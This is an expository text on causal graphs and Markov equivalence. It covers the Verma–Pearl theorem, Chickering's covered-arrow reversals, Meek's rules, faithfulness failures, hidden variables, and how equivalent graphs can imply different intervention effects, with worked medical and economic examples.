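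In one of Spiegler's examples, a central bank's actions affect inflation. In reality, unexpected inflation affects output. But the private sector believes the graph action → inflation ← output, in which output affects inflation and monetary policy has no effect on output. The only path between action and output is blocked at inflation, so the private sector must believe the two are independent.

Suppose that the bank loosens policy half the time, and that output is high in 70% of the periods after it loosens and 30% of the periods after it tightens. The forecasters' formula is

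p(action) · p(output) · p(inflation | action, output)

It requires the overall frequency of high output, which is 50%, but not the frequency after each action. They will therefore expect high output with probability 0.5 whatever the bank does. More data will not change their minds, because it will only make their estimate of the 50% more precise.

Because d-separation is complete, the person has no other commitments of this kind. If Z does not d-separate two variables in R, they are dependent given Z in some distribution p consistent with R. The belief fitted to p equals p, so the person will see the dependence.

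The patient who believes medicine → chemical → health is committed to only one independence, that of medicine and health given the chemical. If the chemical level is unknown, the path from medicine to health is open, so the patient's belief about how medicine and health are related depends on the data.

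## When two graphs are equivalent

The graphs X → Y and Y → X fit the same observations because the joint probability of two variables splits in either order:

p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

The identity also works inside larger graphs. In the medicine example, the patient believed the chain medicine → chemical → health. Suppose a second patient believes the fork medicine ← chemical → health, perhaps because doctors prescribe the medicine after a blood test. A third believes the reversed chain, health → chemical → medicine. Their formulas are

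- Chain: p(medicine) · p(chemical | medicine) · p(health | chemical)
- Fork: p(chemical) · p(medicine | chemical) · p(health | chemical)
- Reversed chain: p(health) · p(chemical | health) · p(medicine | chemical)

The first two terms multiply to p(medicine, chemical) in both the chain and the fork, and the third term is the same. Applying the identity to the chemical and health then turns the fork into the reversed chain. With the 16 observations, the chance that a patient takes the medicine, has a high chemical level and is healthy is 0.225 under all three graphs, calculated as 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.6 for the chain, 0.625 × 0.6 × 0.6 for the fork and 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.6 for the reversed chain.

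The true graph, medicine → chemical ← health, gives 0.188. Its formula contains p(chemical | medicine, health), which nobody can calculate from the frequencies the other three patients measure.

### Three definitions that agree

Researchers define the equivalence of two graphs R and Q over the same variables in three ways:

- **Independences:** R and Q have the same d-separations.
- **Distributions:** every distribution consistent with R is consistent with Q, and vice versa. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, use this definition.
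- **Beliefs:** p_R = p_Q for every objective distribution p. This is Spiegler's definition.

All three definitions pick out the same pairs of graphs, although the definition in terms of beliefs looks the most demanding because it also covers data that fit neither graph. For example, the 16 observations violate the one independence that the chain, the fork and the reversed chain imply, and the three patients still agree. The proof has three steps and assumes, as Spiegler does, that every combination of values has a positive probability, so that all the conditional probabilities exist.

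If two graphs imply different independences, they allow different distributions and can produce different beliefs. Suppose R implies an independence that Q does not. Because d-separation is complete, some distribution p is consistent with Q but violates this independence, so p is not consistent with R. Fitting Q to p returns p, but fitting R to p cannot, because p_R satisfies every independence that R implies. So p_Q and p_R differ. The 16 observations are an example, with the true collider as Q and the chain as R.

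Meek showed that when variables have finitely many values, almost all the distributions consistent with a graph have no independences beyond those the graph implies. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) adds that an arbitrarily small change to the probabilities can remove any extra independences, and that sufficiently small further changes will not bring them back.

If Q and R imply the same independences, they are consistent with the same distributions. Any distribution p consistent with R satisfies all of R's independences, which are also Q's. In particular, each variable is independent of its non-descendants in Q given its parents in Q. The chain rule of probability then simplifies to Q's formula, so p is consistent with Q.

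If two graphs R and Q allow the same distributions, fitting either one to the same data produces the same belief. The fitted belief p_R is the maximum likelihood fit, meaning the one distribution consistent with R that makes data with the frequencies p most probable. A person fitting Q chooses from the same set of distributions by the same criterion, so p_Q equals p_R.

All this assumes a person lets the data determine how causes combine. In *Learning Equivalence Classes of Bayesian-Network Structures*, Chickering (2002) defines equivalence in terms of distributions and warns that this definition is inadequate if the model also restricts the form of the effects, because it considers only independence constraints. One common restriction, which Ambuehl and colleagues describe, is the noisy-OR, in which each cause has its own chance of producing the effect and the effect never occurs without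 a cause. Under this restriction, infection → rash rules out a rash without an infection, and rash → infection rules out an infection without a rash. If everyone with a rash is infected but some infected people have no rash, only infection → rash fits. This problem does not arise when variables have a few values and the probabilities are unrestricted, or when all variables are jointly normal and every effect is linear.

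### The Verma–Pearl theorem

Listing all the d-separations of two graphs and comparing the lists would take a long time. Verma and Pearl found a much shorter test:

Two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same skeleton and the same v-colliders.

The skeleton is the graph without its arrowheads, and a v-collider is a pair of arrows into the same variable from two variables with no arrow between them. The two chains and the fork have the skeleton medicine – chemical – health and no v-colliders. The true graph has the same skeleton but has a v-collider at the chemical, so it is not equivalent to the others.

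Equivalent graphs must pass this test because a graph's d-separations determine both its skeleton and its v-colliders. Two variables have no arrow between them exactly when some set d-separates them, so linking every pair that no set d-separates gives the skeleton.

When three variables have the links x – z – y and no link between x and y, any set that d-separates x and y shows whether z is a collider. If z is a collider, knowing z opens the path x → z ← y, so no set that d-separates x and y contains z. If z is not a collider, the path is open until z is known, so every set that d-separates them contains z. In the six-variable example, where rain or a broken pipe wets the pavement, the season alone d-separates rain from the pipe, so the pavement is a collider between them. Every set that d-separates rain from a slip contains the pavement, so the pavement is not a collider between rain and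 a slip.

The converse, that any two graphs passing the test are equivalent, is less obvious. The test ignores colliders whose parents are linked, and these can differ between equivalent graphs. Verma and Pearl sketch a proof by induction that every open path in one graph has a corresponding open path in the other. A later proof turns one graph into the other step by step and also shows why the fitted beliefs agree.

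### Reversing a covered arrow

In *A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures* (2013, first published in 1995), Chickering calls an arrow x → y covered if the parents of y are exactly x and the parents of x. This means x and y have the same direct causes, except that x is also a direct cause of y.

Let A stand for these shared parents. The factorization formula contains one term for x and one for y, and their product is

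p(x | A) · p(y | A, x) = p(x, y | A) = p(y | A) · p(x | A, y)

The left side comes from the original graph and the right side from the graph with y → x. No other variable's parents change, so the other terms stay the same. Reversing a covered arrow therefore leaves p_R unchanged for every p. The equation is the two-variable identity with A held fixed, and it doesn't depend on any independence in the data.

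The reversal can't create a loop. A loop would need a second route from x to y along the arrows. The last variable before y on that route would be a parent of y and therefore also of x, so the original graph would already contain a loop. The reversal doesn't change the v-colliders either, because any other variable with an arrow into x or y has an arrow into both.

Reversing an arrow that is not covered always creates a loop or changes the v-colliders. In the six-variable example, the season affects whether the pipe breaks, and a broken pipe affects the water pressure. The arrow season → pipe is covered, because the season has no parents and is the pipe's only parent. The arrow pipe → pressure is not covered, because the season is a parent of the pipe but not of the water pressure. Reversing this arrow would create the v-collider season → pipe ← pressure. The new graph would imply that season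 and water pressure are independent, but in the original the season affects the pressure through the pipe.

Reversing season → pipe leaves the pipe with no parents, so pipe → pressure becomes covered. Reversing that arrow too gives pressure → pipe → season → rain, with the arrows around the pavement unchanged. This is absurd as a causal story, since a broken pipe does not change the season. But given any data on these six variables, a person who believed it would form the same joint distribution as a person who believed the original graph.

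Chickering proves that such a sequence of reversals connects any two equivalent graphs. Suppose R and Q have the same skeleton and the same v-colliders, but some arrows point in opposite directions. To find a suitable arrow, put the variables in an order in which every arrow of R points forward. Let y be the earliest variable with an incoming arrow that Q reverses. Several such arrows may enter y, so let x be the latest variable from which one of them comes. The arrow x → y is then covered in R. If it were not, one of the following would have to be true:

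- **y has another parent, z, that is not a parent of x.** If x and z have no link, R has the v-collider x → y ← z and Q does not, which contradicts the assumption. If R has x → z, then Q must reverse x → z or z → y, because it would otherwise contain the loop x → z → y → x. But if Q reversed x → z, the earliest variable would have been z and not y. If Q reversed z → y, the latest parent would have been z and not x.
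- **x has a parent, w, that is not a parent of y.** Then w and y have no link, because y → w would complete a loop in R. Q must keep the arrow w → x, since x would otherwise come before y as the earliest variable. But Q also has y → x, so it has the v-collider w → x ← y, and R does not.

Reversing x → y makes R agree with Q on one more arrow and leaves R's skeleton and v-colliders unchanged. Repeating this step turns R into Q, with one reversal for each arrow that differed. None of these reversals changes the fitted belief, so p_R = p_Q for every p. This completes the proof of the theorem and gives a second proof that graphs with the same independences produce the same beliefs.

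Equivalent graphs also share any property that covered reversals leave unchanged. Chickering uses this to show that equivalent graphs need the same number of measured probabilities. Suppose the chemical has three levels (low, medium and high), while medicine and health are still yes-or-no variables. The chain medicine → chemical → health needs 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 probabilities, the fork needs 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, and the reversed chain needs 1 + 4 + 3 = 8. The collider, which isn't equivalent to the other three, needs 1 + 1 + 8 = 10.

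Some statisticians choose between graphs by scoring how well each one fits the data and subtracting a penalty for complexity. Equivalent graphs fit equally well and are equally complex, so common criteria of this kind, such as the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, always give them the same score. Another popular score, K2, can rank equivalent graphs differently. Chickering attributes this to inconsistent starting assumptions about the probabilities in different graphs, rather than to the data.

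### Every graph with three variables

Three variables can form 25 causal graphs. The Verma–Pearl theorem sorts them into 11 equivalence classes.

| Type of graph | Graphs | Classes | Independences implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 1 | 1 | All three variables are independent. |
| One arrow | 6 | 3, with two graphs each | The unlinked variable is independent of the other two. |
| Two arrows, no collider | 9 | 3, with three graphs each | The outer variables are independent given the middle one. |
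| Two arrows, with a collider | 3 | 3, with one graph each | The outer variables are independent if the middle one is unknown. |
| Three arrows | 6 | 1 | None |

A graph with one arrow can link any of three pairs of variables, in either direction. Neither linked variable has any other parents, so the arrow is covered, and reversing it gives an equivalent graph.

With two arrows, there are three possible skeletons, one for each choice of middle variable. Each skeleton can be oriented in four ways, giving two chains, a fork and a collider. The chains and the fork form a class of three. Reversing the covered arrow X → Y in the chain X → Y → Z gives the fork, and then reversing Y → Z gives the other chain. The collider is alone in its class because reversing either of its arrows would remove the v-collider.

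There are eight ways to direct three arrows, but two of them form a loop. The other six correspond to the six possible orders of the variables. They have no v-colliders, because every pair of variables has a link, so all six are equivalent. Like every complete graph, each of them gives p_R = p for any p. Reversing a covered arrow in such a graph swaps two neighbors in the order. In the graph with X → Y, Y → Z and X → Z, the first two arrows are covered, but X → Z is not, and reversing it would create a loop.

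The graphs of both doctors in the Alzheimer's example can belong to this last class. If each doctor's graph links every pair among plaque, tangles and health, the doctors will agree on every probability in the table of 80 patients, even though they disagree about what a plaque-clearing drug would do.

The number of graphs grows quickly with the number of variables. In *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, a 2001 paper, Gillispie and Perlman (2013) used a computer to sort every graph with up to ten variables into equivalence classes. Four variables give 543 graphs in 185 classes, and five give 29,281 graphs in 8,782 classes. Ten variables give about 10¹⁸ classes, and the program took more than 2,000 hours of computing time.

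As the number of variables grows, the average size of an equivalence class seems to level off at just under four graphs. About 27.5% of the classes with ten variables contain only one graph. For those graphs, ideal observational data would determine the direction of every arrow, if the investigator had measured all the relevant variables and the data contained no accidental independences.

A few classes are much bigger than the average. The complete graphs over n variables form a single class with n! members (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), which is 3,628,800 for ten variables. The graph with no arrows is the only member of its class. Chickering notes that treating all graphs as equally likely at the start has the awkward effect of favoring larger classes. With three variables, it gives a probability of 6/25 to the claim that there are no independences and only 1/25 to the claim that everything is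 independent. With ten variables, the first claim starts out more than three million times as probable as the second. To be neutral about which independences hold, a person would have to spread the probability evenly over classes.

### Superfluous arrows and the direction of inclusion

Two people with equivalent graphs form the same belief from any data. To predict correctly, a person only needs a graph whose fitted belief is right for data that the true graph can produce, which is a weaker condition than equivalence to the true graph.

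Suppose the true graph implies every independence that the person's graph R implies, and perhaps others. Any p that the true graph produces then satisfies all of R's independences, so it is consistent with R and p_R = p. Researchers call this relation inclusion, because one graph's list of independences includes the other's. Two graphs are equivalent when inclusion holds in both directions.

A complete graph implies no independences, so inclusion holds whatever the true graph is. In the medicine example, a patient whose graph links every pair of variables predicts everything correctly, although that graph is not equivalent to the true collider. The two graphs give different beliefs for distributions in which medicine and health are correlated, but the true graph never produces such a distribution.

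Ambuehl and colleagues overlook this when they write that an agent whose graph is not Markov equivalent to the true one "will make mistaken predictions" for some variables and some strengths of the causal effects. The agent will be wrong for some data exactly when its graph implies an independence that the true graph does not. Otherwise, the agent will never be wrong about the joint distribution, even if the two graphs are not equivalent.

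Their statement does hold for a person whose graph, R, has no more arrows than the true one. This follows from a result in *On characterizing Inclusion of Bayesian Networks* (Kočka, Bouckaert and Studený 2013, originally from 2001). To avoid false independences, R must link every pair of variables that the true graph links. Since R has no more arrows than the true graph, it can't link any other pairs, so the skeletons are the same. The v-colliders must also be the same, because a missing or additional one would imply a false independence. So R is equivalent to the true graph. A person who has only turned some arrows around, like the patient who believes the chain, therefore either has an equivalent graph or mispredicts for some data.

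Having more arrows than the true graph is not enough to guarantee correct predictions. Suppose the true graph is the chain medicine → chemical → health → employment, and a person believes a graph with these four arrows:

- medicine → chemical
- chemical → health
- employment → health
- employment → chemical

This graph links every pair that the true graph links, and one more pair. But both paths from medicine to employment contain a collider, so the person must believe that medicine and employment are independent. In reality, the medicine affects employment through the chemical and health. Kočka and colleagues use a four-variable example of this kind to show that comparing links and v-colliders is enough to test equivalence but not inclusion.

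In 1997 Meek conjectured that inclusion holds exactly when a sequence of small changes, each reversing a covered arrow or adding a new arrow, can turn the true graph into R. Kočka and colleagues proved this for graphs that differ in at most one link, and Chickering proved the general case in 2002. *Finding Consensus Bayesian Network Structures* (2011) gives another proof, and *Inversion of Bayesian Networks* (2022) treats the conjecture as a classical theorem. One direction is easy because neither kind of change can introduce a new independence. The harder direction implies that no other kind of mistake is always harmless for prediction.

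The order of the changes matters. Suppose the medicine has no effect on the chemical, so the true graph has only the arrow health → chemical, which is covered. Reversing this arrow and then adding medicine → chemical gives the patient's chain, medicine → chemical → health. The patient's graph has one reversed arrow and one extra arrow, but their predictions are all correct. They measure the effect of the medicine on the chemical, find that it is zero, and conclude that the medicine does not change their chance of being healthy.

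If the medicine does affect the chemical, the true graph contains medicine → chemical. The arrow health → chemical is no longer covered, because the chemical has a parent that health lacks. Reversing this arrow removes the v-collider and produces the false belief that the medicine is associated with better health. The patient makes the same mistake about the chemical and health in both cases, but it distorts their predictions only when the medicine affects the chemical.

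These results concern long-run frequencies. In a small sample, unnecessary arrows make predictions less reliable, because the person has to estimate more probabilities from the same number of cases. In a complete graph with ten yes-or-no variables, the last variable requires 512 probabilities, one for each combination of the other nine. A sample of a few hundred cases would contain no examples of many of those combinations.

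## Which arrows data can settle

Equivalent graphs have the same skeleton and the same v-structures, but their other arrows may point in different directions. Observational data can therefore identify at most an equivalence class. The data settle only the compelled arrows, those that point the same way in every graph in the class.

The essential graph, also called a completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG), represents a whole class in one graph. It has the skeleton that all members share, with an arrowhead on every compelled arrow and a plain line wherever the arrow's direction varies between members. For the patient who believed medicine → chemical → health, the essential graph is medicine – chemical – health, because the fork and the reversed chain belong to the same class. The true graph, medicine → chemical ← health, is the only member of its class, so it is its own essential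 graph.

An arrow can be compelled without being part of a v-collider. In the six-variable example, rain and a broken pipe both wet the pavement, which gives the v-collider rain → pavement ← pipe. Wet pavement makes people slip. If that arrow ran from the slip to the pavement, rain and the slip would form another v-collider, so every member of the class has pavement → slip. The other three lines, rain – season – pipe – pressure, stay undirected. Their arrows can point away from any one of these four variables, so the class has four members.

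### Meek's rules

To construct the essential graph, an investigator first uses the independences in the data to find the skeleton and the v-colliders. Meek's rules then direct some of the remaining lines. Each rule turns a – b into a → b because b → a would lead to a loop or to a v-collider that the data do not contain. *Active causal structure learning with advice* (2023) lists four situations in which this happens:

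1. **c → a, and c and b have no link.** The arrow b → a would create the v-collider c → a ← b.
2. **a → c → b.** The arrow b → a would complete a loop.
3. **c → b ← d, a has lines to both c and d, and c and d have no link.** With b → a, avoiding loops would require c → a and d → a, which form a new v-collider.
4. **d → c → b, a has lines to both c and d, and b and d have no link.** With b → a, avoiding loops would require c → a and then d → a. The arrows from b and d into a would form a new v-collider.

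The investigator applies the rules until nothing changes. The order doesn't affect the result, and the rules find every compelled arrow. According to *Fast Causal Orientation Learning in Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2022), the first three rules are enough when the investigator starts from the skeleton and the v-colliders. The fourth rule is needed only when some directions come from another source, such as dates.

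### Four variables and twelve graphs

Suppose A, B and C are all linked to each other, and D is linked only to C. The triangle has six directions without a loop, and the line between C and D has two, which makes 12 graphs. They fall into four classes:

| v-colliders | Graphs | Compelled arrows | Independences |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | none | D is independent of A and B given C. |
| A → C ← D and B → C ← D | 2 | A → C, B → C, D → C | D is independent of A and B. |
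| A → C ← D only | 1 | all four | D is independent of A, and of B given A and C. |
| B → C ← D only | 1 | all four | D is independent of B, and of A given B and C. |

The six graphs with C → D have no v-colliders. In the six with D → C, any arrow from A or B into C creates a v-collider. Two of these six have no such arrow, so they are in the same equivalence class as the six with C → D. Another two have arrows into C from both A and B, and the last two have an arrow into C from only one of them.

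In the third class, the v-collider A → C ← D determines the other two arrows. D has no link to B, so B → C would create a second v-collider, and rule 1 therefore gives C → B. This makes A → C → B a directed path. B → A would turn that path into a loop, so rule 2 gives A → B.

The second class has more v-structures, but data can settle fewer of its arrows. A and B both point into C, and the edge between A and B can point either way without creating a cycle or a new v-structure, so data can't settle its direction.

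### How large the classes are

The four classes have three members on average, but eight of the 12 graphs are in the largest class, so a graph picked at random belongs to a class with an average of 5.8 members. Larger graphs are also spread unevenly among classes. In Gillispie and Perlman's count for ten variables, more than a quarter of the classes had only one member, but those classes contained about 7% of the graphs.

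Schmid and Sly (2022), in *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes*, proved that the expected class size of a randomly picked graph stays below a fixed limit, however many variables there are. This is only limited evidence that observational data usually settle most arrows, because picking all graphs with equal probability favors those with many arrows. In Gillispie and Perlman's count, the median class with ten variables has about 25 of the 45 possible links.

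Real causal structures are probably sparser, as Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) argue in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*. They prove that if the average number of links per variable stays fixed, class sizes grow almost exponentially with the number of variables. Sparse graphs tend to contain many variables whose only parent has no parents. The arrow between such a pair is covered, so reversing it gives an equivalent graph. If 20 of these arrows share no variables, each can be reversed separately, and the class has at least 2²⁰ members, over a million.

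A class that large has too many members to list in practice, but they can still be counted. Each undirected part of an essential graph can be directed independently of the others, as long as it gains no loop or v-collider. If there are two such parts, and one allows three arrangements and the other allows two, the class has six members. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (Wienöbst, Bannach and Liśkiewicz, 2022) uses this fact to give the first counting method whose running time is polynomial in the number of variables. Its worst-case time is proportional to n⁴ for n variables, whereas several earlier methods needed up to 2ⁿ times as long.

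### When effects cancel out

Learning a graph from independences requires faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those that the true graph implies. This assumption fails when effects cancel out.

Suppose an outdoor sensor controls the heating in a house. Cold weather cools the rooms directly, but it also turns up the heating, which warms them. The true graph has three arrows:

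- outdoor temperature → heating
- heating → indoor temperature
- outdoor temperature → indoor temperature

If the heating exactly offsets the weather, outdoor and indoor temperature are independent. Indoor temperature still varies with the heating, because the residents sometimes adjust it themselves. At any given level of heating, a colder day means a colder house. An investigator who assumes faithfulness will infer the graph outdoor temperature → heating ← indoor temperature. This graph fits the data perfectly but implies that turning up the heating does not warm the house.

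Meek's result that almost all distributions are faithful rules out only exact cancellation. In a finite sample, effects that nearly cancel cause the same problem. Suppose the heating offsets 90% of the weather's effect, and that outdoor temperature, the residents' adjustments and the other influences on the rooms are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. The correlation between outdoor and indoor temperature is then 0.07. With data from 100 days, a standard test at the 5% level would detect it only about 11% of the time, and raising that to 80% would take almost 1,600 days. The other relationships are strong enough to show up in 100 days, so the investigator would usually draw the same wrong graph.

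Larger graphs offer more opportunities for such mistakes. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and each pair can be tested while controlling for any of 256 sets of the other eight variables, which makes 11,520 possible tests. A single mistaken v-collider can also cause Meek's rules to point arrows the wrong way elsewhere in the graph.

### Experiments, dates and the shape of effects

An investigator who has narrowed the possibilities to one class needs another kind of information to choose among its members.

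Experiments are the most direct source of evidence about an arrow's direction. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2011) gives a test for whether a set of experiments can distinguish two equivalent graphs. For each experiment, the test deletes from both graphs the arrows into the variables that the experiment sets. If the two graphs still have the same skeleton every time, the experiments can't distinguish them. The test assumes that every variable is left alone in at least one dataset, which is always true if some of the data are observational. Someone who sets X in every dataset can't distinguish Y → X from no link, because setting X removes that arrow.

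Suppose the true graph is one of the eight in the class, and an experimenter sets C at random. Any of A, B and D that respond to the change in C must be its children, and the others must be its parents. This settles the direction of three of the four lines. If A is a parent and B is a child, rule 2 settles the fourth.

If the eight graphs are equally likely, an experiment on C leaves an average of 1.75 possible graphs, compared with 2.25 for an experiment on A or B and 5 for one on D. The counting method of Wienöbst and colleagues also works for the smaller classes that remain after an experiment, so researchers can use it to compare possible experiments in large graphs.

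Dates can also settle arrows, because an effect can't come before its cause. If D happens before C, the line between them must be D → C. In the class of eight, rule 1 then gives C → A and C → B, and only the line between A and B has no direction yet. A complete time order would settle every line, but it would not rule out a hidden common cause. For example, a barometer falls before a storm, but both result from a drop in air pressure.

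The third source of information is the form of the effects. Suppose Y = X + noise, where X and the noise are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Y is then −2, 0 or 2, and the best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2. This prediction is right when Y is −2 or 2, but off by 1 when Y is 0. Since the size of the error depends on Y, X can't be a linear function of Y plus independent noise. An investigator who knows that the effect is linear and the noise independent can conclude that X causes Y.

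Data can't settle the direction of the arrow between X and Y in a linear model if X and the noise are both normally distributed. The error in predicting X from Y is uncorrelated with Y, and for jointly normal variables that means it is independent of Y. The linear model therefore fits equally well in both directions. A theorem of Darmois and Skitovich implies that this is the only such case, apart from trivial ones with no effect or no noise.

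The conclusion depends on assuming linearity. A person who lets the data determine how causes combine, as in the fitted belief p_R, would have no reason to prefer either direction.

### Hidden variables

So far, we have assumed that the data include every common cause of the variables. If some are hidden, there may be no correct graph over the observed variables.

Ali, Richardson and Spirtes (2009), in *Markov Equivalence for Ancestral Graphs*, give an example with two randomized treatments for AIDS patients. The first treatment affects the risk of an infection, and the second affects disease progression. A patient's underlying health, which nobody measures, affects both outcomes. The observed variables then have this skeleton:

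first treatment – infection – progression – second treatment

The first treatment is independent of progression, so infection must be a collider, with an arrow from progression. The second treatment is independent of infection, so progression must also be a collider, with an arrow from infection. The line between infection and progression therefore needs an arrowhead at both ends, which a DAG does not allow.

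Ancestral graphs do allow it. In these graphs, an arrowhead at a variable means that the variable does not cause the one at the other end, directly or indirectly. The two-headed arrow infection ↔ progression means that neither causes the other, and here it shows that they have a hidden common cause.

The data are rarely this informative. If we know only that x and y are correlated, then x → y, y → x and x ↔ y are all possible. For any set of observed variables, there are infinitely many graphs with hidden variables, as Zhang and Spirtes (2005) point out in *A Transformational Characterization of Markov Equivalence for Directed Acyclic Graphs*. Two ancestral graphs can also have the same skeleton and v-colliders without being equivalent, because some colliders with linked parents matter too. *Faster algorithms for Markov equivalence* (Hu and Evans, 2020) gives an efficient test that accounts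 for these colliders.

Hidden causes also make the classes of observationally equivalent graphs much larger. Jahn and colleagues studied random graphs in which any two variables may have a hidden common cause, and proved that the average class size grows at least exponentially in the square of the number of variables. Graphs in the same class can even differ in which pairs of variables are linked.

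Some causal conclusions hold even when there may be hidden causes. In the four-variable example, the only graph in the third class has the arrows A → C, D → C, C → B and A → B. With hidden causes possible, the v-collider at C shows only that C does not cause A or D, because a hidden variable might explain why either of them is correlated with C.

But C must still cause B. D and B are independent given A and C, which they would not be if C were a collider between them. So at least one arrow on the path D – C – B points away from C. It can't point to D, so it points to B.

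A must cause B as well. Knowing C opens the path D – C – A – B at C, so knowing A must block it. A is therefore a non-collider on this path, with an arrow to either C or B. Since C causes B, A causes B in both cases.

### Learning about one more variable

A person who overlooks hidden causes can be misled by accurate data. Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026), in *Causal Persuasion*, give an example in which MBA degrees are correlated with higher salaries but have no effect on them. Ability and social skills make people more likely to get an MBA and also raise their salaries. Job experience also raises salaries but is unrelated to getting an MBA.

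An employee who knows only about education and salary might believe salary → education, because high earners choose to get MBAs. A business school then runs a campaign about the value of combining an MBA with experience, and the employee learns how experience relates to education and salary.

If the employee's graph were right, experience would affect education through salary, and the two would be correlated. But they are independent overall and correlated only among people with the same salary. Someone who earns a lot with little experience is probably able or socially skilled, and so is more likely to have an MBA. Among graphs with only these three variables, only education → salary ← experience fits. The employee therefore reverses the arrow between education and salary. This new belief is also false, and it makes the degree look worthwhile.

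The employee mistakenly assumes that there are no hidden common causes. If there may be some, the v-collider implies only that salary does not cause education.

If an employer tries to correct the mistake by pointing out the role of ability, the employee will see that education and salary are still correlated among equally able people, and will keep the arrow. The employee will drop it only after also learning about social skills. Removing a false arrow of this kind generally requires revealing every common cause, while the school needed only one extra variable to reverse it.

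Burkovskaya and Starkov prove a limit to this kind of persuasion. If a listener accepts a causal claim only when every graph that fits the disclosed data supports it, no selection of variables can convince them of the reverse of a true causal relationship. If higher salaries really led people to get MBAs, the school could not have persuaded the employee that MBAs raise salaries. A less careful listener, who accepts any story that fits the data, would need to see only the correlation between MBAs and salaries.

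Burkovskaya and Starkov also describe stronger evidence, which uses two independent causes of education that are unrelated to salary once education is known. A scholarship lottery and the distance to the nearest business school might qualify. They would form a v-collider at education, and rule 1 would give education → salary. This conclusion holds even if there may be hidden causes, by the same argument that showed C causes B.

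In the example, the school could not produce this evidence. People who get an MBA despite living far from a business school tend to have more ability or better social skills than other graduates, and so earn more. Distance would therefore still be correlated with salary among people with the same education.

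## Why equivalent graphs can recommend different actions

The graphs education → salary and salary → education work equally well for guessing a stranger's salary from their education. But an employee deciding whether to get an MBA has to choose between them, because only the first implies that the degree would change their salary.

Any two different but equivalent graphs disagree, for some data, about the effect of setting a variable. They have the same skeleton, so at least one arrow is x → y in one graph and y → x in the other. Suppose x and y are correlated, and all the other variables are independent of them and of each other. Then setting x changes y according to the first graph but not the second.

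### The Alzheimer's table

Here are the 80 patients from Ellis and Thysen's example again, with the share who are healthy in each group:

| | Without tangles | With tangles | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| With plaque | 7 of 10 (70%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Without plaque | 18 of 30 (60%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

Suppose a drug removes plaque and does nothing else directly, so that giving it amounts to setting plaque from outside. One doctor believes that plaque causes tangles and that both affect health. On this view, removing plaque also reduces the share of patients with tangles from 75% to 25%:

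p(healthy | do(plaque)) = 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40

p(healthy | do(no plaque)) = 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.50

A second doctor believes that tangles cause plaque and that both affect health. On this view, the drug can't change tangles, which half of all patients have:

p(healthy | do(plaque)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50

p(healthy | do(no plaque)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

The first doctor will prescribe the drug and the second will refuse to. The second doctor thinks patients with plaque do worse only because more of them have tangles. Both graphs are complete and therefore equivalent, so more records of the same kind would not settle the argument.

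There are four other complete graphs over these variables. What each one implies about removing plaque depends only on the parents it gives to plaque:

| Parents of plaque | Number of graphs | Healthy if all have plaque | Healthy if none have plaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 40% | 50% |
| tangles | 1 | 50% | 40% |
| health, with or without tangles | 3 | 45% | 45% |

In the last row, the disease produces the plaque, so removing the plaque makes no difference.

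This calculation simplifies the model that Ellis and Thysen use, which includes the treatment as a fourth variable. Their doctor chooses between treatment a, after which almost no patients have plaque, and treatment b, after which almost all do. Two possible graphs share these arrows:

- treatment → plaque
- tangles → plaque
- plaque → health
- tangles → health

One graph adds treatment → tangles, and the other adds tangles → treatment. Two doctors might disagree about the arrow's direction because they disagree about when the tangles were measured. The arrow is covered, so reversing it gives an equivalent graph, although neither graph is complete. A doctor with the first graph expects 50% of patients to be healthy after treatment a and 40% after b, while a doctor with the second expects 40% after a and 50% after b.

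### Adjusting for the parents

The parents matter because setting X deletes the factor p(x | parents of X) from the factorization formula, which is the same as dividing the joint distribution by it. Summing over everything except y and the parents of X then gives

p(y | do(x)) = the sum, over all values of the parents of X, of p(y | x, parents) · p(parents)

If Y is a parent of X, intervening on X does not affect Y, so p(y | do(x)) = p(y). *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2013) calls this the adjustment formula for parents. The second doctor used it when averaging over patients with and without tangles.

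*Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann, 2009) builds a method on this formula for investigators who don't know the true graph. The investigator finds the equivalence class and calculates the effect of X on Y under each graph in it, which gives a list of possible effects. *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) explains that the calculation needs only the parents of X in each graph, so the investigator doesn't have to write out every graph.

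For the effect of plaque on the chance of being healthy, the list is −10 points twice, +10 points once and zero three times. The table alone therefore can't show that plaque affects health at all. If the investigator also knew that health comes last in the causal order, that would rule out the zeros. Plaque would then have an effect of 10 points, but its sign would still be unknown.

Sometimes all the effects on the list have the same sign. In an example from Maathuis and colleagues, a one-unit increase in B raises both A and C by 0.8. With the other variables held fixed, Y rises by 2 for each unit of B and falls by 1 for each unit of A or C. The total effect of B on Y is 2 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.4. The other two graphs in the class contain the chains A → B → C and C → B → A. In each, B affects only one of A and C, so its effect on Y is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. An investigator who can't tell the three graphs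 apart still knows that B raises Y by at least 0.4 per unit.

Maathuis and colleagues rank each possible cause by the smallest absolute effect on its list. They applied the method to data on a bacterium that produces vitamin B2 to pick genes worth testing in experiments.

*Identifying causal effects in maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graphs* (Perković, 2019) gives a graphical test for whether every graph in a class must imply the same effect of X on Y. A path from X to Y in the essential graph is possibly causal if no arrow between any two of its variables points back toward X. The graphs are guaranteed to imply the same effect if and only if no possibly causal path from X to Y starts with a plain line.

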